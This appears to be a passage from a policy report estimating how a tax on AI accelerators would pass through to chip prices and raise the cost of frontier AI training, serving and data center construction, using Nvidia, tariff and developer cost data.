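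A new generation also makes the price harder to define. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue from a one-gigawatt data center had grown from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. She also said that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous system. So the price per gigawatt rose 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, while the price per token probably fell a lot. Outsiders could not tell if Nvidia set Vera Rubin's launch price a little higher to cover expensive memory.

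The 15% increase in server prices is no easier to interpret, because a server contains parts that Nvidia doesn't make. Suppose a server sells for $100, with $70 of Nvidia's products, $10 of memory the builder buys separately and $20 of other parts. If the memory doubles in price and the other parts stay the same, Nvidia's products account for only $5 of the $15 increase, a rise of 7%. If only Nvidia's products become more expensive, they rise by 21%. With a final margin of 72.5%, the pass-through rate would be 1.6 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second.

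Fortune reports that the increases vary with how much memory the server has. This suggests that at least part of the increase reflects memory costs, rather than Nvidia charging as much as customers will pay. "More than 15% in many cases" is not an average, and customers with smaller increases had less reason to talk to a reporter.

Nvidia's revenue forecast doesn't separate prices from quantities. On the August call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said he assumed that some of the forecast 70% growth in fiscal 2028 came from higher prices. Huang talked about demand and new products instead of saying how much. Revenue growth of 70% would require 48% more output if prices rose by 15%, or 64% more if they rose by 3.45%.

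### Is expensive memory a good stand-in for a tax?

The memory shock resembled an excise on all chips in that it hit everyone who makes accelerators, so Nvidia's rivals couldn't easily undercut it. Fortune notes that the big cloud companies' own chip programs also depend on getting memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Oil refiners, too, found it easier to pass on costs that their competitors shared.

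Nvidia expected its costs to rise several months before its price increases took effect, and it absorbed the difference in the meantime. This suggests that Nvidia would pay a new excise on existing orders and try to recover it on later ones. By August, customers already knew about price increases that would begin early the next year, so the delay would probably be months rather than years, at least for customers without long fixed-price contracts.

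But memory became expensive largely because of AI. Kress called tight memory supply a symptom of the same surge in demand that was driving Nvidia's growth. That surge would have allowed Nvidia to charge more even if its memory costs had stayed the same. A tax wouldn't come with such a surge, so Nvidia may be able to pass on less of an excise than the price increases of 2027 suggest.

A memory shortage can also limit how many accelerators Nvidia makes. If Nvidia has enough memory for 90 chips instead of 100, the market-clearing price rises, and it can charge more without losing sales it could have made. A moderate excise wouldn't reduce the memory available, so it wouldn't raise prices in this way.

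Nvidia raised prices during a shortage. With output fixed, higher costs alone wouldn't have led it to charge more than the market-clearing price, so either it had been charging less than customers would pay and rationing its chips, or demand grew enough to support a higher price. Both are probably true. If Nvidia was charging less than it could, expensive memory gave it the same kind of excuse to raise prices that a tax would.

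Nvidia could have absorbed its growing costs, although Fortune's report describes the price increases as a sign that it couldn't. The extra $4.6 billion is only about 6% of Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter, but the company still decided to charge more. The clearest lesson for a chip excise is that large margins didn't stop Nvidia from planning to pass on a cost.

If Nvidia had spare capacity and raised its price by $1 to $2.30 for each $1 increase in its costs, a 10% ad valorem tax would raise the $100 price by $2.50 to about $5.70. If Nvidia were rationing its chips, the tax could raise the price by the full $10.

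### A 15% share of H20 sales

The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The US government banned its sale there in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Huang and President Trump agreed on 6 August that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The Commerce Department approved the export licenses two days after the agreement, and AMD made a similar deal.

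This charge would work like a tax, though neither the companies nor the government called it one. For every $100 a Chinese customer paid, Nvidia would keep $85, which is equivalent to a 17.6% tax on the pre-tax price. In the earlier single-seller example, it would raise the price by about 2% with linear demand and by 18% with constant elasticity. If the H20s were already built and nobody else wanted them, their marginal cost would be close to zero. Nvidia would then have had almost no reason to change the price and would have borne nearly the whole charge.

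The Tax Policy Center predicted that the charge would raise the price of American chips in China and make them less competitive. It also expected more smuggling and more effort by China to produce its own chips. It cited a Wall Street research firm's estimate that the charge would bring in about $2 billion, which would require sales of about $13 billion.

According to a summary by the software company VectorShift, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At 15%, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million. There seems to be no public record of how much Nvidia paid.

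Kress said at the time that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. She didn't mention the 15% charge. The charge may have discouraged a few buyers, but Nvidia sold $50 million of chips in a market that Huang valued at about $50 billion a year, so other obstacles clearly mattered more.

We can learn almost nothing about pass-through from this. An economist would want to compare the price of an H20 just before and just after the charge began, but Nvidia couldn't legally sell the chip in China for the previous four months. The few sales afterward reflected politics and competition from Chinese chips as well as the charge. The effect on Nvidia's margin would also have been too small to detect, since $7.5 million is about 0.01% of its $57 billion revenue that quarter.

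The deal's legal basis was also weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Tax Policy Center doubted that the payments were voluntary if Nvidia couldn't get a license without them.

### The tariff of January 2026

A few months later, the government found another way to charge for chips going to China. Nvidia's H200, a more powerful version of the H100, is made in Taiwan. According to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, Nvidia has to pay the tariff on these chips before selling them to Chinese customers. Because the government collects the money as a tax on imports, it avoids at least the most obvious constitutional objection to an export tax.

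The tariff also covers AMD's MI325X. The day before Trump announced the tariff, the Commerce Department said it would consider export licenses for these chips case by case, if Chinese buyers passed a screening and the exports didn't affect supply to American customers. The tariff's legal basis is Section 232, a national security law, not the emergency law behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court rejected in February.

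Sales have again been small. On the August call, Kress said H200s for customers in China made up less than 1% of data-center revenue in the July quarter, or less than $890 million. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, Nvidia would have owed less than about $220 million on those sales.

The true figure could be much lower, because importers pay a tariff on the value they declare at the border. If Nvidia imported a chip at a declared value of $10,000 and later sold it for $30,000, a 25% tariff would be $2,500 rather than $7,500. A company might reduce a chip excise in the same way, by importing accelerators from its own foreign subsidiary at a low price. Legislators could prevent this by taxing the first sale to an independent customer.

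Kress also said that these shipments had lower gross margins than the rest of the company's sales. A tariff lowers the percentage margin even when buyers pay all of it, so the lower margins don't show that Nvidia was absorbing the tariff. Suppose the $100 chip from the earlier example carries a $25 tariff that Nvidia counts as part of its direct costs.

| Nvidia's response | Price | Cost including tariff | Profit per chip | Gross margin |
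|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the whole tariff | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| Passes on half | $112.50 | $50 | $62.50 | 56% |
| Passes on all of it | $125 | $50 | $75 | 60% |
| Doubles its price | $200 | $50 | $150 | 75% |

A lower margin is therefore consistent with any pass-through rate below 4. It could also be unrelated to the tariff, since Nvidia might be charging less for the H200 because it is an old product. Even if Nvidia absorbed the whole tariff and earned a 50% margin on these chips, they would have lowered its overall margin by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

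No reliable series of H200 prices in China seems to cover the months before and after the tariff, and the chip could not be sold there legally for most of the earlier period. In its November forecast, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-center accelerators in China.

### Why the tariff left American data centers alone

The January tariff exempted chips for use in US data centers. Without that exemption, it could have been much more important than a charge on exports to China. American cloud companies import most of their AI hardware, so a 25% tariff on all of it would have been a large national tax on accelerators.

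In *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, Stan (2026) describes a narrow tariff. It covers only chips that fall in three customs categories and have certain levels of performance and memory bandwidth. It also has seven exceptions, including those for repairs, research, startups, the public sector and data centers. The data center exception is by far the most valuable.

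*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and that importers paid almost none of the tariff on them. Applying the full 25% to all of them would have cost about $36 billion, though some may have fallen outside the tariff's technical limits anyway.

| Measure | What analysts predicted | What has happened |
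|---|---|---|
| 15% share of H20 sales: revenue | About $2 billion | At most about $7.5 million in the October 2025 quarter |
| 15% share of H20 sales: price | Higher prices in China | No useful comparison |
| 25% tariff: chips for China | No published estimate of pass-through | Less than $890 million of H200 sales in the July 2026 quarter, at below-average margins |
| 25% tariff: US data centers | Large economic costs if the exemption ends, according to a trade association | Almost no tariff paid |

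American buyers barely paid the tariff in its first year, so we can't conclude from that year that a 25% tax on accelerators doesn't raise their price in the United States.

The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep it, but Stan found that the report was still unpublished on 27 August. The January proclamation also allows wider tariffs that could cover complete servers as well as chips. A cloud company planning a data center for 2028 therefore has to guess whether its hardware will cost a quarter more.

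If the exemption ended, economists would finally have a large tax on accelerators to study. They could compare the price of the same rack in Texas and in Ontario. As with the 2025 tariffs, though, the comparison would not show any price cut Nvidia made everywhere.

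## How much of the cost of frontier AI is hardware?

If accelerators make up 40% of a cost, a 10% rise in their price raises that cost by 4%. Published estimates of hardware's share vary widely, mostly because they are shares of different totals.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. Buying the hardware for that run would have cost about $800 million. The hardware was still useful when the run ended, so the $40 million includes only part of its price.

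A model costs more than its final training run. Before that run, the company pays researchers to try out many ideas and rents or buys the chips for their experiments. Serving the finished model to users takes more computing power. An accelerator tax would raise costs by different percentages for one training run, for all research and training, for serving, and for building a data center.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

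Cottier and colleagues start with the price of one chip, add the cost of the equipment around it, and then calculate how much of that combined value a training run uses up. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 H100s that it bought a year earlier for $25,000 each.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one chip | | $25,000 |
| Add the rest of the server | × 1.64 | $41,000 |
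| Add the network between servers | × 1.23 | $50,400 |
| Value after one year | × 0.72 | $36,500 |
| Value lost in a year of use | × 0.32 | $11,800 |
| Value lost in 90 days | × 90/365 | $2,900 |
| All 10,000 chips | × 10,000 | $29 million |

The 1.64 comes from comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with the price of eight separate GPUs across three older generations. The 1.23 follows from an estimate that the network accounts for 19% of a cluster's cost.

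The next two steps depend on how fast chips improve. The computing power that a dollar buys had been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, so Cottier and colleagues assume that an old chip loses 28% of its value each year. The 0.32 is the same rate expressed continuously (0.14 × ln 10), which works well for training runs much shorter than a year.

To estimate the additional cost of electricity, Cottier and colleagues multiply each chip's rated power by the fraction it typically draws, the overhead for cooling, the number of hours and the price of power. If each chip in the example uses an average of 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $1.7 million to the cost of the run, or 6% of the total.

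Across a sample of frontier models released up to the end of 2023, accelerators averaged 44% of the cost of the final training run. The rest of the server averaged 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. These shares are approximate and exclude the data center building, its maintenance and loan interest.

### Adding the researchers

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project for four models. They assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. To estimate staff costs, they counted the people credited on each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their time on the model, and used a median annual cost of $330,000 per person, including shares in the company.

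Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the cost of developing these models, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. If pay in shares is left out, hardware's share rises to between 61% and 76%. Accelerators are about half of the hardware cost, since 1 ÷ (1.64 × 1.23) is 0.50, so they made up roughly 23% to 32% of the total cost with pay in shares included.

Later evidence suggests that experiments account for more of the cost than this. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

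| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. OpenAI's total is about ten times the cost of its final runs, well above Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu include basic research and models that a company never released, which don't belong to any one model's budget.

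Their cost estimate for the final runs is also uncertain. They divide the number of calculations in a run by the chips' actual speed, which they assume is 15% to 35% of the theoretical maximum for most training, and then multiply the resulting hours by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, most of the computing would still have gone to other research, so a developer that budgeted only for the tax on its final run would miss most of what it owed.

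### Computing in the developers' accounts

Anthropic's securities filing, amended in November, gives the most recent figures for a frontier developer. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so operating costs were about $34.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of those costs, or 55%.

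Computing's share of Anthropic's costs depends on which other costs are counted. In the third quarter, computing came to $9.9 billion, or 56% of the company's operating costs. Those costs include a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, computing was about 68% of operating costs.

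Epoch AI has divided up the 2025 spending of three developers in more detail. The table adds Anthropic's 2026 figures.

| Company and period | Total costs | Research and training compute | Serving compute | Staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |
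| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $34.5 billion | 55% with serving | | 45% |

Much of the apparent fall in computing's share of Anthropic's costs, from 70% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, may be due to accounting differences. The 2025 figures come from press reports of a company projection, and Epoch AI calls its estimate somewhat speculative. If the projection left out stock-based pay, the comparable 2026 figure is closer to the 68% above, and computing's share has hardly changed.

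Serving has become much cheaper relative to revenue. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents per dollar on all its computing, including research. If half of that went to research, serving cost 29 cents per dollar.

OpenAI's figures are less direct. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft. Some of that money wasn't for computing, because Microsoft has also had a right to part of OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI also rents computing from several other companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion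 for 2025, which is also half of the $34 billion.

Computing therefore accounts for between 50% and 70% of what these developers spend. Not all of that goes to hardware, because a developer that rents chips also pays for the cloud company's electricity, buildings, interest and profit.

The profit can be large. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, on short-term deals that it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Both may well use the same chips, in which case accelerators make up a smaller share of the price of the short-term deals.

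This spending does not include the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay in future, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months from the end of September, but that is still far more than the $39 billion a year Anthropic was spending at the third-quarter rate.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

Companies usually describe the size of an AI data center by its power capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October 2025, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data center full of GB200 racks costs about $35 billion.

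*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a cost of about $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for the building and its equipment. The blog techflie (2025) gives Bernstein's figure for GPUs' share of the cost.

| Part | Share of the total | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39% | $13.7 billion |
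| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Ordinary processors and storage | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Power and cooling equipment | About 33% | $11.6 billion |
| Remainder, including land and buildings | About 11% | $3.7 billion |

At 72 GPUs per rack, this works out to about $32,000 per GPU, within the range Jensen Huang gave for the B200.

Other estimates differ on the total but roughly agree on hardware's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion (68%) is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt, with the same hardware share.

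Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports figures from the chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's racks. A gigawatt would power up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, for a total of $32 billion in hardware.

Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 forecast of the industry's investment, calculates costs per GPU. It assumes $80,500 for a Rubin GPU and its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt for the data center, and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. At 3 kilowatts per GPU and a 20% overhead for cooling and other losses, the data center costs about $45,000 per GPU and the new power supply about $9,000.

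| Estimate | Nvidia system | Total per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | GB200 | $35 billion | $20 billion | 58% |
| Epoch AI | GB200 | $38 billion | $26 billion | 68% |
| Goldman Sachs | Vera Rubin | $45 billion | $27 billion | 60% |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | $47 billion | $32 billion | 69% |
| Jensen Huang | Vera Rubin | $60 billion | $40 billion | 67% |

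Some of the difference between the totals comes from what the gigawatt powers. Epoch AI's $38 billion figure assumes a gigawatt for the computing equipment alone. If the gigawatt also covers cooling, it can power fewer servers, and the cost is about $30 billion. The estimates also differ in which networking and other equipment they include.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* attributes 60% of about $716 billion in industry-wide investment to computing hardware, 10% to networking and 30% to physical infrastructure.

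### How much of Nvidia's revenue is accelerators?

Nvidia could earn $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell and $40 billion from Vera Rubin, but these figures cover much more than accelerators. On Nvidia's August call, Colette Kress said the Vera Rubin figure also includes CPUs, the links between GPUs, the networks between racks, and a separate chip for generating tokens quickly that came from Nvidia's partnership with Groq.

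Nvidia could also earn these amounts only from a customer that bought everything from it. The $40 billion is $8 billion more than Foxconn's estimate for all the racks, and a customer that used another company's switches would spend less with Nvidia.

For Blackwell, Nvidia's revenue of $25 billion per gigawatt is close to Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion for all servers and networking. Bernstein's figure for the GPUs alone is $13.7 billion, so an excise on bare accelerators would apply to only a little over half of Nvidia's revenue, while an excise on complete systems would apply to nearly all of it.

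Bernstein's breakdown puts accelerators at about 68% of the cost of the computing hardware. Cottier and colleagues' multipliers imply 50%, partly because they used the prices of complete Nvidia servers, which include a markup on the other parts. If we take 60% as a middle figure, accelerators account for $15.6 billion of Epoch AI's $38 billion, or 41% of the cost of building the data center.

### How long the chips last and how busy they are

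Chips wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do, so hardware's share of the yearly cost of a data center is higher than its share of the construction cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of GB200 systems costs $8.5 billion a year. Its estimate counts 24% of the price of servers and networking, and 13% of the price of the facility, as a cost each year. Both rates include the return that investors expect.

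Applying those rates to the construction costs gives an approximate breakdown. The electricity cost is the yearly bill at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the equipment drawing 71% of its maximum power on average.

| Cost | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Facility, land and utility works | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
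| Staff, maintenance and other costs | $0.1 billion | 1% |

Foxconn's estimate of the electricity bill for Vera Rubin is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion a year. But Foxconn puts yearly hardware depreciation at six times that, so hardware remains the much larger cost even when power is expensive.

Hardware's share of the cost depends on how long servers last. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. With the other costs unchanged at $2.3 billion, hardware is 82% of the total in the first case and 67% in the second.

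A long life for chips looks more plausible now than when Cottier and colleagues wrote. At their rate of depreciation, a chip is worth 38% of its original price after three years. Rising rents for old Hopper chips suggest a slower decline, but the shortage may explain this, and old chips could lose their value quickly once new ones are plentiful.

A data center owner pays for the chips and the building whether or not the chips are in use. If the chips are busy only half the time, the hardware and building costs per hour of useful work are twice what they would be if the chips were always busy. Hardware's share of the total cost barely changes, because electricity is the only large cost that falls when the chips are idle.

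Cottier and colleagues charge a training run only for the hours it uses, so they leave out idle time between runs. If a cluster is idle for a fifth of the year, the hardware cost of each run should be 25% higher than they estimate. Chips used for serving are probably idle more often than chips used for training, because a company needs enough of them for its busiest hour and fewer people use AI in the middle of the night.

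### In-house and rented chips

A company that uses its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's markup, so accelerators are a smaller share of its costs. The difference is hard to estimate because nobody sells a bare TPU to the public. For the TPU v4, which Google introduced in 2021, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an equivalent GPU. They used the geometric mean of the two, $5,200, as their estimate of Google's cost. The true cost could easily be half or double that.

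This is one reason staff made up 49% of the estimated cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, the highest share of the four models. The other is its list of 941 contributors, some of whom may have done even less work on it than Cottier and colleagues assumed.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* describes a more recent comparison by Morgan Stanley, in which Nvidia's Blackwell systems cost about twice as much as Google's and Amazon's chips. If the accelerators in Epoch AI's data center cost half as much and everything else cost the same, their share of construction costs would fall from 41% to 26%.

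Morgan Stanley also estimates that Nvidia's chips do two to eight times as much computing per watt as in-house chips. A company using in-house chips would therefore need more electricity and more buildings to do the same amount of computing, which would further reduce the accelerators' share of the cost. The eightfold figure probably overstates Nvidia's advantage, since Nvidia's highest score uses a less precise number format that doesn't suit every task.

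Anthropic pays more than Google's cost for TPUs. It rents some through Google's cloud and leases others through Broadcom. Epoch AI explains that institutional investors lend the money for these systems up front, with Broadcom and Google backing the payments, so Anthropic also has to cover the lenders' interest.

Renting can reduce the accelerators' share as much as using in-house chips does. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same training runs at public cloud rents instead of the cost of owning the hardware, the totals were about twice as high on average. The chips were the same, so their share of the bill was about half as large. Big developers pay less than public rents under long contracts, but in a shortage they may still pay well above the owner's costs.

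### Low, central and high shares

The shares below are for accelerators alone, at their pre-tax price, including Nvidia's markup. The last column gives the central figure for an excise on complete systems, which also include networking and ordinary processors.

| Total cost | Low | Central | High | Complete systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data center | 26% | 41% | 47% | 68% |
| One final training run, computing only | 22% | 44% | 56% | 73% |
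| All research and training, with staff | 11% | 31% | 42% | 51% |
| Serving users | 18% | 40% | 56% | 66% |

For construction, the low figure comes from the data center with in-house chips at half the price. The high figure uses Foxconn's 69% for hardware's share of the cost and Bernstein's 68% for accelerators' share of the hardware cost.

The central estimate is that accelerators make up about 44% of the cost of a final training run. Hardware is 73% of the yearly cost estimated by Epoch AI, and accelerators are 60% of the hardware cost. This estimate applies to a developer that owns its chips or rents them at a price that just covers the owner's costs, including a normal return. The low estimate assumes rents twice as high, and the high estimate assumes that hardware lasts three years and accelerators are 68% of its cost.

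The cost of research and training also includes staff. Computing was 51% to 71% of the total for Cottier and colleagues' four models. It was 75% of the combined cost of research computing and all staff at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, though some of those staff weren't researchers. The table uses computing shares of 50%, 70% and 75%. The central result of 31% is near the top of the 23% to 32% range that Cottier and colleagues' figures imply for older models.

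Serving models takes few extra staff. About 81% of what OpenAI counted as the direct cost of its 2025 revenue went to Microsoft, and some of the rest probably went to other cloud companies. The table therefore uses 80%, 90% and 100% as assumed values for computing's share of the cost of serving.

The low and high columns each combine several assumptions that may not all be true at once, so the true figures for a developer with long contracts are probably nearer the middle. A developer that depends on short-term rentals in the current shortage is probably closer to the low column. Computing made up 55% of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026. If accelerators were 44% of that computing bill, they would be about 24% of its total costs, but its expensive short-term deals make the real share lower.

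## How much would a given rate raise the cost of frontier training and serving?

A chip tax raises the price buyers pay for accelerators by an amount that depends on the tax rate and the pass-through rate. The total cost of training or serving then rises in proportion to the accelerators' share of that cost.

For the first step, let P be the price of an accelerator without the tax, t the ad valorem rate and r the pass-through rate. Once the tax begins, the seller may choose a different pre-tax price, p. The government collects tp on each chip, so the buyer pays p + tp. By definition, the buyer's price has risen by r times the tax:

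p + tp = P + r × tp

This makes the new pre-tax price P ÷ [1 + t(1 − r)]. As a fraction of the old price, the increase for the buyer is:

tr ÷ [1 + t(1 − r)]

Suppose a chip sells for $100 before a 25% tax is introduced. If r is 0, the buyer still pays $100. If r is 0.5, the seller cuts its pre-tax price to $88.89, the government collects $22.22 and the buyer pays $111.11. If r is 1, the buyer pays $125. If r is 1.5, the seller raises its pre-tax price to $114.29 and the buyer pays $142.86.

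The second step is to multiply the rise in accelerator prices by the taxed accelerators' share of the total cost. If they make up 40% of a cost, a 25% tax raises it by 0%, 4.4%, 10% or 17.1%, depending on the price rise from the first step.

A specific tax is simpler, because its size doesn't change with the seller's price. A tax of $3,500 on a $35,000 chip raises the buyer's price by 10% times r.

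### Training and serving at four tax rates

In the central estimates above, accelerators make up 44% of the cost of a final training run, 31% of the cost of all research and training (including staff), and 40% of the cost of serving. If the pass-through rate is 0, the tax raises none of these costs, whatever its rate.

| Tax rate | Pass-through rate | Rise in chip price | One final training run | All research and training | Serving |
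|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 15.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 1 | 25% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 42.9% | 18.9% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
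| 50% | 1 | 50% | 22.0% | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 100% | 44.0% | 31.0% | 40.0% |

The chips' share of total cost is also uncertain. With a 25% tax and full pass-through, moving from the low to the high estimate of that share changes the cost increase from 5.5% to 14% for a final training run, from 2.8% to 10.5% for all research and training, and from 4.5% to 14% for serving. The pass-through rate, r, matters more. Changing it from 0 to 1.5 raises the central estimate for a final run from 0% to 18.9%.

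If the tax covered complete systems instead of bare accelerators, a 25% rate with full pass-through would raise the cost of a final training run by about 18%, all research and training by 13%, and serving by 17%.

These figures apply to a developer that owns its chips, or one whose cloud company adds the whole increase to the rent.

They also assume that every chip in use has been taxed, which wouldn't be true until some time after the tax began. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continued, nine months after the tax began, about half of all the computing power sold up to then would have been taxed.

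### Which pass-through rate fits which market?

If chips are scarce and Nvidia already charges the market-clearing price, r is about 0 until companies have had time to adjust their capacity. If Nvidia rations its chips, r is about 1, but only until the price reaches the market-clearing level.

Suppose that level is 12% above what Nvidia now charges. Nvidia could then pass all of a 10% tax on to its customers. Under a higher tax, it could raise the total price by only 12% without losing sales, so r would fall to about 0.54 with a 25% tax and 0.32 with a 50% tax. No single pass-through rate in the table would then apply to all four tax rates.

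With spare capacity and the 75% margin used in the earlier examples, r for an ad valorem tax is about 0.15 if demand is linear and exactly 1 if demand has constant elasticity. Nvidia's planned price increases after the memory shock suggested an r of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 for a 10% tax.

| Market | 10% tax | 25% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips at the market-clearing price | 0% | 0% | 0% |
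| Rationed chips, 12% below that price level | 4.4% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Spare capacity, linear demand | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Spare capacity, constant elasticity | 4.4% | 11.0% | 22.0% |

The percentages are increases in the cost of a final training run. The first row would stop holding at a high enough rate.

A pass-through rate of 1.5 is hard to get from an ad valorem tax, since demand with constant elasticity gives only 1. Demand would have to be less sensitive at high prices than constant elasticity implies, or rivals would have to use the tax as an opportunity to raise prices together. Something like this may have happened with washing machines in 2018. The 1.5 rows are therefore a reasonable upper limit but a poor forecast.

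### A billion-dollar training run

No recent public estimate gives the cost of a single frontier run. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, based on GPT-4's $40 million cost and growth of 2.4 times a year. With growth of 3.5 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's November figures, the same starting point would give about $4.7 billion. A $1 billion run is still a convenient example because its figures are easy to scale.

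Accelerators account for $440 million of that run's cost. Other servers and networking account for about $290 million, and buildings, electricity and running costs for about $270 million.

| Tax rate | Added cost if r is 0.5 | Added cost if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11 million | $22 million |
| 10% | $21 million | $44 million |
| 25% | $49 million | $110 million |
| 50% | $88 million | $220 million |

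The developer would pay far more tax on the experiments before the final training run than on the run itself. Final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a developer with a $1 billion final run would spend about $10 billion on research computing in total, and a 25% tax with full pass-through would add about $1.1 billion to that total.

The buyer also has to pay the tax when the chips arrive, long before it has finished using them. If the run lasts 90 days and hardware costs 24% of its price per year, the cluster contains about $7.4 billion of accelerators. A 25% tax on them is about $1.9 billion, of which $110 million is a cost of the run and the rest is a cost of the cluster's later work.

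Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If accelerators make up between 22% and 44% of that, a 25% tax passed on in full by both Nvidia and the cloud companies would have added $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion to that quarter's costs, or 3 to 6 cents for each dollar of revenue. The increase would probably have been closer to the lower figure, because Anthropic paid high short-term rents and also uses Google's cheaper TPUs.

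*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating margin, before stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters, largely because of expensive short-term computing. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. So in the worst case, a 25% chip tax would have hurt Anthropic about as much as ordinary business changes did in one quarter.

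### A one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of GB200 systems costs $38 billion to build. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, including about $15.6 billion for accelerators.

| Tax rate | Accelerators only, r = 0.5 | Accelerators only, r = 1 | Complete systems, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
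| 25% | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 50% | $3.1 billion | $7.8 billion | $13.0 billion |

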